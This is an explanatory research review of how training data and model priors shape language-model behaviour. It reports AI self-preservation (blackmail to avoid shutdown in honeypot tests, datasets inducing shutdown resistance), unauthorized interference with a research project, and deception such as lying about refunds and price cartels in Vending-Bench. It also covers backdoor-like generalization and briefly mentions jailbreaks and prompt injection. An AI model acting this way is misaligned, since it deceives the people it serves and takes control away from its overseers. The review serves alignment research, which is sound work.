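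*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related failure of filtering. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic tool-use transcripts made it more likely to leak information in a honeypot. Filtering the harmful actions out of the transcripts didn't meaningfully reduce the effect. In both studies, researchers selected transcripts by the assistant's actions, which were a poor guide to what a model would learn.

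### Advice to people facing a dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training data that looked less like the test, since success would then be better evidence of a general improvement. Their best dataset, "difficult advice", consists of chats in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one chat, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than the analysts. The assistant declines to pick a threshold. It asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests automating the easily reversible measures and speeding up the approval process.

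Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios with ethical reasoning.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, filtered responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, responses with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million | about 1% |
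| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not revised | similar | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | similar | 19% |

The last two rows show the results of leaving out steps used to produce the advice. Claude drafted each prompt and revised it to sound more like a real person. It then wrote a response under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, reread the whole exchange alongside the constitution's relevant section, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Skipping the final rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit, while skipping the prompt revision made no clear difference.

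The table doesn't show that teaching principles is 28 times as efficient as covering the failing cases. Advice without the final rewriting did slightly worse than the plainest refusals, though it used a tenth as many tokens. The quality of the responses made a large difference in both kinds of scenario. The honeypot responses came from added instructions and didn't go through the final rewriting, so the advice and honeypot data differed in both the situation and the care taken over the answers. Honeypot scenarios with equally careful answers might have needed far fewer than 85 million tokens.

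The advice was also more closely related to the failure than it looks. The dataset covers a broad range of situations, but its makers aimed it at a weakness they already knew about. The process began with a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and Claude then listed the principles in the constitution that seemed relevant.

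Training the model on advice to other people changed what it did when it faced the dilemma itself, which a rule about answering users would not explain. In one response to the blackmail scenario after this training, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted the shutdown as the company's legitimate decision. Models that blackmailed Kyle had often called it an "ethical gray area". The persona selection model predicts this transfer, since a character who gives scrupulous advice about oversight probably respects oversight too.

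### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original failure. Safety training might have rewarded the wrong behavior, other training might have generalized badly, or the safety data might have had gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model didn't use tools. This resembles the case of reading C, in which a model refuses harmful requests in chats but not when using tools. No number of chat examples could rule out that reading.

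On this account, the model treats a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. Much of its training text about AI systems was probably science fiction in which they behave badly.

In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Its safety training therefore seems to have become partly attached to the Claude character. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, and the test can't show where the bad behavior under other names came from.

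An experiment with fictional stories is more informative. The researchers had a pretrained model write 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in accordance with the constitution, none of them specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots. They trained one copy of a base model on the stories and then on a generic set of chats, and a second copy on the chats alone. The copy trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. Since the later fine-tuning was the same, the difference came from the prior acquired from the stories.

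Larger collections had larger effects. Documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories showing an AI with good "mental health", for example one that sets boundaries and handles self-criticism well. Adding these reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

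The model learned the facts less well when the researchers presented the same content as chats, with a user asking about the assistant's values, instead of documents. They suggest that a model could learn from such chats either that the new information is true or that the assistant makes things up when people ask about this topic. Even training on documents left a gap between what the model reported as Claude's beliefs and what it reported as its own.

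The evidence against the two rival explanations is weaker. Anthropic trained a smaller model on a scaled-down version of its later training, focused on alignment data. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon leveled off. In other runs, models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning still behaved better than the others afterward. Alignment training doesn't seem to have caused the problem. But these runs used environments aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training for other abilities, such as coding, contributed to it. The success of the stories doesn't establish the cause either, because good examples could reduce a failure whatever produced it.

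Other experiments support the broader claim that documents can shape later behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also supports this claim, though many of its documents showed an AI in a situation similar to a test question. Documents that change the prior can therefore also cover the failing cases. The documents cost only about $500 for roughly a billion tokens.

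It is less clear how long such effects last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined this question. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), summarizing the evidence in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, report that some of the effects disappeared during later training for capabilities.

### The same refusals for different reasons

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow safety data while keeping the number of examples fixed. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and made it helpful but not safe. The resulting model gave harmful responses to 92.1% of the 240 requests in their safety test. They then trained copies on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests.

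A larger model wrote the safety responses, following one of four short constitutions. Three based ethics on consequences, duties (deontology) and the virtues of a rational agent, respectively. The fourth, called "subordinate", required the assistant to serve human goals without choosing its own. For each constitution, one copy trained on many kinds of harmful requests, one only on harassment and one only on illegal activity. The table gives the share of harmful responses across the whole test.

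| Constitution | Broad safety data | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequences | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the narrowest training removed most of the harmful responses, including in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the data. The duty model trained on illegal activity, for example, gave harmful responses to 15.2% of requests for misinformation, compared with 90.7% before training. But the virtue model was the safest only with broad data, and the consequences model was safest when the data covered only harassment.

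Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should also judge an ethical outlook by its *projectability*, a term from Goodman's work on which patterns people can reasonably extend to new cases. They define it as how far an alignment approach continues to perform as expected when tests move further from the training data. They suggest that a model aligned to a sound ethical theory could do well on familiar cases but behave unpredictably on others if pretraining didn't give it a robust and coherent picture of someone who holds that theory.

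The models learned from the reasons in their training responses as well as from the refusals. Those responses often reached the same decision for different reasons. All four constitutions led to a refusal when a user asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, but one refusal cited the damage to the workplace and another the coworker's inviolable dignity. To check that the models had learned more than a general tendency to behave well, the researchers asked them about 360 ethical statements. After training on harassment alone, the consequences model gave the utilitarian answer to 84% of the relevant statements and the duty-based answer to 32%. The duty model gave the duty-based answer to 96% and the utilitarian answer to 35%. Before training, both rates had been a little above 60%.

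The ranking is much less secure than this result. Del Pinal and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of constitution and data, and their significance tests treat five answers to the same request as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. Across the whole test, the four constitutions ranked in the same order with the illegal-activity data as with the broad data, so the order changed for only one of the two narrow datasets. The researchers also didn't vary pretraining or measure how well the original model represented each outlook. Differences in the wording of the training responses could explain the change in ranking without any difference in the prior.

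Breadth of coverage made a larger and more consistent difference. With the same number of examples, models trained on broad data did better than those trained on either narrow dataset under every constitution. The choice of narrow category also mattered for requests about chemical and biological harm. Models trained on harassment data gave harmful responses to these requests 32% to 44% of the time, while those trained on illegal-activity data did about as well as those trained on broad data. The illegal-activity data may have included some chemical or biological requests, since the researchers removed these only from the harassment data.

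Khursheed and colleagues tested more directly whether giving reasons for rules improves training, and found little benefit. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said only that the constitution assigned the rules, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. The resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. None behaved better than the original model in a test of agentic misalignment, and two did somewhat worse. These results challenge Anthropic's emphasis on reasons only to a limited extent, because national interest is an odd reason to avoid harming people and each constitution had a single training run on a fairly small model.

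The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers 60% of the time and the original model did so 82% of the time, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models had reasoned that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers. It also lied more often on a separate honesty test after the training, while the constitution-trained models' rate of lying barely changed. With enough direct training, the models behaved much the same on the rewarded kind of request whatever their priors, but their justifications and the training's side effects still depended on those priors.

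### Cost and reach

Anthropic also got better results by extending its safety training to new contexts, which took little extra work. Its reinforcement learning for harmlessness had mostly used harmful requests in plain chats. Kutasov and colleagues left the user's messages unchanged, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster. In the introduction to their post, they write that this reduced misalignment "substantially", but in the results section they call the improvement "small but significant". The more varied system prompts may account for some of the improvement. Either way, the examples that included tools made it harder for the model to learn that its safety training applied only in plain chats.

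Training on the honeypot scenarios helped less in other situations. It didn't improve results on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior among the experimental models. Anthropic's products show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypot scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. These two products differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison between the experimental models is better evidence.

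According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on honeypot scenarios, so its score shows that covering such cases in training can work. Later scores are weaker evidence about any particular method because the scenarios are now well known. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that current models from several developers refuse the published versions, and calls for harder, less public ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures and found that recent Claude models sometimes interfered with a research project without permission, although the models told the team. The search favored scenarios that produced failures, so it can't show how common such behavior is.

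Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, with its own tests, and the result favors the approach its constitution already recommended. The researchers also tried many datasets and highlighted the most successful, so the best figures are probably somewhat optimistic. OpenAI, a competitor, has published some supporting evidence. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's training on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved behavior beyond the domains in the training data. That method combines broad aims with many concrete cases, and Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that principles and demonstrations worked best together.

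Token counts also leave out much of the work. Producing the three million tokens of advice took a constitution, several rounds of drafting by a capable model and many rejected datasets. The documents about the constitution, another form of broader teaching, eventually exceeded 300 million tokens, more than three times the largest honeypot dataset. Even at that size, the model trained on them still had a blackmail rate of 25% before reinforcement learning.

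Also, once a model has trained on honeypot scenarios, a good score on them is no longer strong evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). They avoid it for blackmail because they regard the blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure. A developer has to judge whether a failure is narrow or broad before it can know which kind of data to collect.

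## Whether reading the data reveals what it will teach

A colleague or an outside auditor can read explicit training data before training starts and object to any example. This review protects a developer only if the reviewers can foresee what the model will learn, including side effects.

Subliminal learning shows that people reading a dataset sometimes can't tell what it will teach a model. An auditor might at least wonder why a dataset consisted of lists of numbers, so data that look like normal training material are a more realistic test.

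### Predicting the effects of ordinary-looking data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built such a test on a large scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They released 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 prompts and responses, that each make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviors. The behaviors include recommending self-harm, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and behaving as if it were the nineteenth century. An automated search produced most of the datasets by favoring candidates that changed a small model's behavior, read naturally and contained few clues to the effect that a language model could find.

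One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress. An automated judge rated it as natural as real training data. Yet a small Qwen model fine-tuned on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets, eight for each behavior. Each participant read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviors for each. They saw ten examples from a dataset and could open the rest, which they did in 35% of trials. One of the nine datasets was an attention check whose examples openly showed the behavior. Four people failed it, and the other 21 made 168 predictions, taking a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

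After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets induced several of the eight behaviors, so they counted a prediction as correct if the dataset induced the chosen behavior at all. They also reported the stricter score they had planned.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset induces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior the dataset was meant to induce | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

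The more generous score is hard to interpret. In the study, 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have scored about 67%, better than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, usually gave this answer when it missed the intended behavior. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning simply made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals.

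The stricter score better measures what people learned from reading. By that score, the researchers gave about 35 correct answers out of 168, compared with 21 expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right nearly three times as often, so the examples contained clues that most of the researchers missed. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the automated auditors whose answers set each dataset's difficulty rating, and the 64 datasets were chosen to vary in difficulty.

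The most important limitation is that the datasets were selected for surprise, so the 63% figure is little evidence of how well researchers would foresee the effects of ordinary training data. Participants scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that the automated auditors found easiest and only 5 points above chance on the hardest, so the average depends on the mix of datasets. Even in this collection, reading the data clearly helped language models. When three auditors chose from the list of eight behaviors, all three missed the intended one for 20% of the datasets, compared with the 67% expected if they had guessed independently at random.

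In another respect, the study was easier than a real audit, because participants knew that each dataset had a side effect and had a short list of possibilities that included it. A developer reading a new dataset has no such list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Nobody knows how often ordinary datasets have effects like these. Ye and colleagues argue that the size of their collection shows that earlier examples weren't rare coincidences. But a search through thousands of candidates can show that such datasets exist, not how often a developer would produce one by accident. Many of the effects are small. A dataset could qualify with as few as three test responses showing the behavior, as long as the rate was clearly above the model's usual one. Some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

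### Side effects that carry over to other models

The datasets came from a search that used a single small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so their effects could have been specific to it. Ye and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning five other models (two Llama models and three larger Qwen models) on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behavior became significantly more common in all five. They conclude that the side effects are "largely properties of the data rather than of one model", which would make it reasonable to predict them from the data alone.

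Similar priors could also explain the result, and the six models probably have them because all learned from large amounts of human text. They would then learn similar lessons from the same data, even though each lesson depended on the prior. The test therefore can't show whether the lessons depend on the data alone or also on priors the models share.

Of the datasets whose effects the automated auditors predicted correctly, 84% worked on all five models, compared with 53% of those whose effects none of the auditors predicted. One explanation is that readers predict effects using associations that most models share, while the effects they miss more often depend on details of a particular model. Another is that surprising effects tend to be weaker and so pass a significance test less often. Either way, a test on a different model is most likely to miss the same effects that careful reading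 misses.

### Harmless examples that add up

A few datasets that researchers made by hand in 2025 show more clearly what readers miss. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 answers to the request "Name a bird species", all of them names that people used in the nineteenth century but no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It said there were 38 American states and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia made the model act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes made it give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

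An attentive reader would notice that the bird names are old, but would find it harder to predict how far the model will extend the pattern. The model could learn to speak like someone from the nineteenth century, or to use old names for birds and behave normally otherwise. Both interpretations fit the 208 answers equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its prior.

Betley and colleagues suggest that this prior might come from GPT-4.1's training texts, which probably include many with nineteenth-century speakers and none in which someone acts like a Victorian only when asked about birds. The model may therefore represent the general persona more easily than the narrow one. They distinguish explaining a result afterward from predicting it. They offer no general theory of which narrow datasets will have broad effects, and they think one may be difficult to find.

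The same work produced the 90 biographical answers matching Hitler that also featured in the inoculation experiments, and they show why checking examples one at a time can fail. Each answer, such as a liking for Wagner's music, is harmless and would fit many other people. But if, for illustration, one person in three would give each answer and the answers were independent, the chance that a random person would give all 90 would be 1 in 3⁹⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴³. A filter that examines each answer separately therefore finds nothing wrong, even though a model that learns from all of them can identify Hitler. After training, the model also gave Hitler's views on politics, which the researchers had carefully kept out of the data.

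Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment, conceded in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that a person might recognize someone as famous as Hitler from the answers. But a model can recognize much more obscure figures, and his team obtained similar effects with American presidents who appear far less often in internet text. Reading a dataset as a whole is therefore better than reading it one example at a time, but the reader may need knowledge as broad as the model's.

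Sometimes even a knowledgeable reader could plausibly predict two different outcomes. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *Terminator 2* and later films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, in which he plays a killer, it sometimes adopted the killer's goals. An online commenter pointed out that the goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognize. The researchers agreed that this made the result easier to predict, but replied that a reader could just as reasonably have expected the model to protect the heroine, because a later film shows the good Terminator protecting her in 1984.

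In another experiment, the result depended on the random seed. The researchers trained a model to act as a particular American president whenever the prompt contained a string of digits with that president's number in a fixed position. They left some presidents out of the training data to test whether the model would work out the code. With some seeds it learned to identify the missing presidents perfectly, and with others it stayed near chance, although training error fell smoothly in both groups. No one could have predicted from the data which result a particular run would produce.

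### Using the model to make the forecast

If readers fail because they don't know a model's associations, the model itself may help with the forecast before any fine-tuning takes place. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, developed a method for this. They run every training example through the model and record its internal activity at the end of the example, as a list of numbers for each layer of the network. Averaging these lists over all n examples gives a summary of the dataset:

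**h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n**

They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favorite animal is. While it answers, they add a multiple of the summary h to its activity at each layer, so that the ordinary activity a becomes a + αh, where α sets the strength of the effect. They use these answers to predict how the model would answer after training. On one dataset, the method took about seven and a half minutes of computing, compared with 42 minutes for fine-tuning.

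Wang and colleagues tested it on datasets that secretly encourage a preference for pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. People and language models had screened the examples to remove anything that pointed to the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one.

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
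| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed almost all of the increase. The method forecast a rise for New York, but the preference fell sharply. Most of that fall probably had nothing to do with the hidden preference, because fine-tuning on a control dataset without that preference reduced the rate for New York to 0.8%. The method may have detected a real push toward New York that a general effect of fine-tuning outweighed, but a developer who relied on the forecast would still have been wrong about the finished model.

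The close results look better than they should because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A developer making a real forecast would have to choose α without knowing the outcome, and the choice can change the forecast substantially. In one of their tests on Reagan, using a summary of only four examples, the forecast was 15.6% with α at 1, 17.6% at 2 and 0% at 3, where the model's output began to become nonsensical.

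A keyword search and GPT-4o, both using only the text, detected none of the preferences, but the researchers had already used similar checks to remove suspicious examples. The test therefore shows that the method can find something in data that have passed such checks, but not how it compares with reading when the data are unscreened.

The same dataset could also have different effects on different models. Training on the New York data reduced the preference in Qwen3-14B but increased it in Qwen2.5-32B, an older and larger model. The panda data raised the preference to 30.0% in Qwen3-14B and 63.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. A single forecast based only on the text could not be right for both models. Wang and colleagues' method at least allows for the difference, because it computes the summary and tests the answers inside the model the developer plans to train.

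*Persona vectors* are another way to screen data using a model's internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activity on examples with and without the trait. They can then use it to turn the trait up or down, which is why Qureshi compares it to a dial. They can also use it before training, by measuring how much more strongly a dataset's responses point in that direction than the model's own responses would. A dataset that points strongly toward malice is worth checking more closely, even if every response seems harmless.

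A vector only detects the trait it was built to detect. A developer with vectors for malice and flattery could easily miss a dataset that makes the model act as if it were in the nineteenth century. Wang and colleagues' method is similarly limited, because its test questions have to touch on the behavior that changes. Both methods therefore help most with side effects that a developer has already thought of.

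### Side effects in a commercial model

Developers have also found such effects in models that the public uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that part of the previous version's training "inadvertently contributed" to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. That part had focused on business skills and on robustness against other agents that try to take advantage of the model. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

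The case shows that a developer with full access to its own training material can fail to foresee what the material will teach. It is weaker evidence that a careful reader couldn't have foreseen it, because Anthropic hasn't published the material and a connection between hard bargaining and dishonesty seems fairly easy to see in hindsight. A reader using the persona selection model would ask what kind of character is good at getting the better of opponents in business.

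Removing the training seems to have had a drawback. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals than Opus 4.7.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The missing training may not explain the whole difference. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from Andon Labs, the company that runs the simulation, suggests that Opus 4.8 also had memory problems at maximum effort. It used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more often. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that removing the training also contributed to Opus 4.8's weaker resistance to *prompt injection* (hidden instructions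 in material that a model reads) compared with Opus 4.7, because practice against hostile agents might have helped with that. This is a guess, but it fits the general pattern in which one set of examples teaches both a wanted skill and an unwanted tendency.

The business training also can't easily account for all the dishonesty. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, had behaved deceptively in the simulation too, with practices that included lying about refunds and forming price cartels. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often, but the later model Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic has said only that the training contributed to the problem in Opus 4.7, and it hasn't published an experiment showing how much.

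### Tracing a failure back to the data

When a developer publishes its data, others can check such explanations. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behavior. The collections can differ by accident in wording or format, and a model may use these differences to decide which behavior to use.

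Their automated search for such mistakes found examples in models from several companies. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 responded as if the message were a riddle. Because the search looked for failures, it can't show how common they are in normal use. However, the failures it found were fairly stable, and rewording the prompts reduced them only slightly.

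The training data for those models are private, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, released all of its training data.

| What the fine-tuning data contained | What the model did |
|---|---|
| About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding collection | Wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language |
| 220 prompts about the model's own identity | Sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models |
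| About 250 questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane | Denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |
| A math collection with many prompts in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and answers that used a Python tool | Invented results from the tool, which it couldn't run, more often when a question contained LaTeX |

A person reading the examples one at a time would have little reason to object to most of them. It is correct, for instance, to say that James Watt didn't invent the airplane. The problem is that the collection has no questions in the same form about people and things they really did invent. A reader would have to compare many examples to notice this, and Tülu 3's fine-tuning data contain about 940,000. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person almost eight working years.

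Software can count words and formats much faster, but someone has to decide what to count. Murray and colleagues' tracing method avoids this problem by starting from a bad response. It finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to that response in the relevant way, then counts which features their prompts share. For the unrequested code, formal vocabulary appeared 831 times among the 1,000. The method works well for diagnosis, but it can't be used until a model has misbehaved.

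They then tested one of these diagnoses by retraining. Removing the questions about false inventions made models less likely to deny real ones. Adding questions about real inventions, with correct answers, had a similar effect, and every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The added questions are separating examples because "correct false claims" and "deny any claim in this form" lead to different answers. Other data mattered too. The questions about false inventions belonged to a collection of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users, and leaving out that collection also reduced the denials.

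Murray and colleagues conclude that many surprising behaviors reflect unintended patterns in the training data, and that developers can in principle fix them. The retraining experiment supports this for the inventions, but it didn't include the reinforcement learning that usually follows, which can strengthen or weaken such habits. It also didn't test why the model extended the pattern from false inventions to true ones.

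## Whether priors can be inspected, and what advantage explicit data keeps

If a dataset's effect depends on the model that learns from it, developers could examine the model as well as the data. They can read a document directly, but they have to infer a prior from the model's answers, what it learns in trial runs, or its weights and internal activity. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) lists characterizing inductive biases among the areas that still need progress. Researchers have mostly relied on broad concepts such as a bias toward simplicity, and they still match training methods to datasets largely by trial and error.

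### Sampling and trial fine-tunes

The easiest way to inspect a model's priors is to ask it questions before fine-tuning and count how often it gives each kind of answer. This shows which responses are already likely, and so which training examples the model would assign low probability. According to Tan and colleagues, those low-probability examples change a model most.

Sampling easily misses rare tendencies. If a behavior appears in none of 1,000 sampled answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. A more basic problem is that samples show only current behavior, while the prior concerns how the model will behave after further training. Many of the RoBERTa models could recognize a grammatical feature but still relied on a superficial one when both fitted the labels.

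In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, but these predictions were poor. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fit the model's force predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. This difference would have been hard to detect from the orbit predictions alone.

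Vafa and colleagues measure which situations a model treats as the same by fine-tuning it many times on small datasets, a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers label every board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the model on a few labeled games, and record its answers for other games, then repeat the process with new random labels. A model that generalizes by board should give matching answers each time for two games that end with the same board, and should often give different answers for games that end with different boards.

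On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71. Yet around 90% of the pretrained model's preferred moves were legal. Further tests suggested that the pretrained models grouped boards by their legal next moves, which were most of what the models needed to know to predict moves.

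A developer could use the same approach on safety data. It could fine-tune several copies of a model on refusals that occur only in chats, then give each copy an email account and see which still refuse. This would measure fairly directly how the model tends to interpret those refusals.

However, the method can only test hypotheses that someone has thought of. The earlier study of nine-letter strings, for example, overlooked the rule that most of the transformers had learned. A preference measured on one dataset may also fail to hold on another, as McCoy and colleagues found with the GRU. Vafa and colleagues' main results come from fairly small models trained on a single domain, where the researchers knew the correct description of the world.

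### Tracing documents and comparing activity

*Influence functions*, a method from statistics, work backward from an answer to the training documents that contributed to it. They estimate how much more probable an answer q would become if a document d had slightly more weight in training:

**influence of d on q ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)**

Here g(d) is the direction in which the weights would move to make the document more probable, and g(q) is the corresponding direction for the answer. H describes how sharply the training error rises when the weights move in each direction, so its inverse gives more importance to changes that raise that error only slightly. Ye and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to study how large language models generalize.

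Such a method could help test Anthropic's suspicion that blackmail in its honeypots came partly from science fiction about AI. But someone has to observe the blackmail first, and outsiders can't use the method without the pretraining corpus. The formula also estimates the effect of a small change in one document's weight, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of removing ten thousand similar documents at once. A tendency learned from millions of texts may also have no single important source.

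Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through both versions of a model and averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens. They added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity to see how its answers changed, and also converted it into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these words included "culinary", even though the web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.

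They gave these clues to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained to do.

| What the agent could use | Identified the broad objective | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to the models, without activity differences | 39% | 1% |

One of the models had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, and the agent identified this preference without asking any questions. The comparison can therefore reveal something a model learned that a person reading the dataset would miss.

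The strong traces seem to be specific to narrow fine-tuning, where every example has something in common. The broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. When Minder and colleagues mixed the false-fact data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 on their five-point scale. In some cases, mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well, but the traces mostly faded faster than the facts did. The method tests what training did, so a developer can learn about the prior from it only by using it on trial runs.

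### Learning the prior from people

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2020 that developers should try to give a model a better prior instead of working around the one it has. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later essay, explains his motivation. People will eventually want AI systems to answer questions whose answers nobody can check. A model could learn to give accurate answers, or to give the answers that look best to the people training it. If people judge correctly on the questions they can check, the two policies give the same answers to all of them. Nobody can write a training example that separates the policies, because it would have to come from the questions people can't check. The prior then determines which policy the model learns, and Christiano argued that giving the best-looking answers may be simpler for a network to learn.

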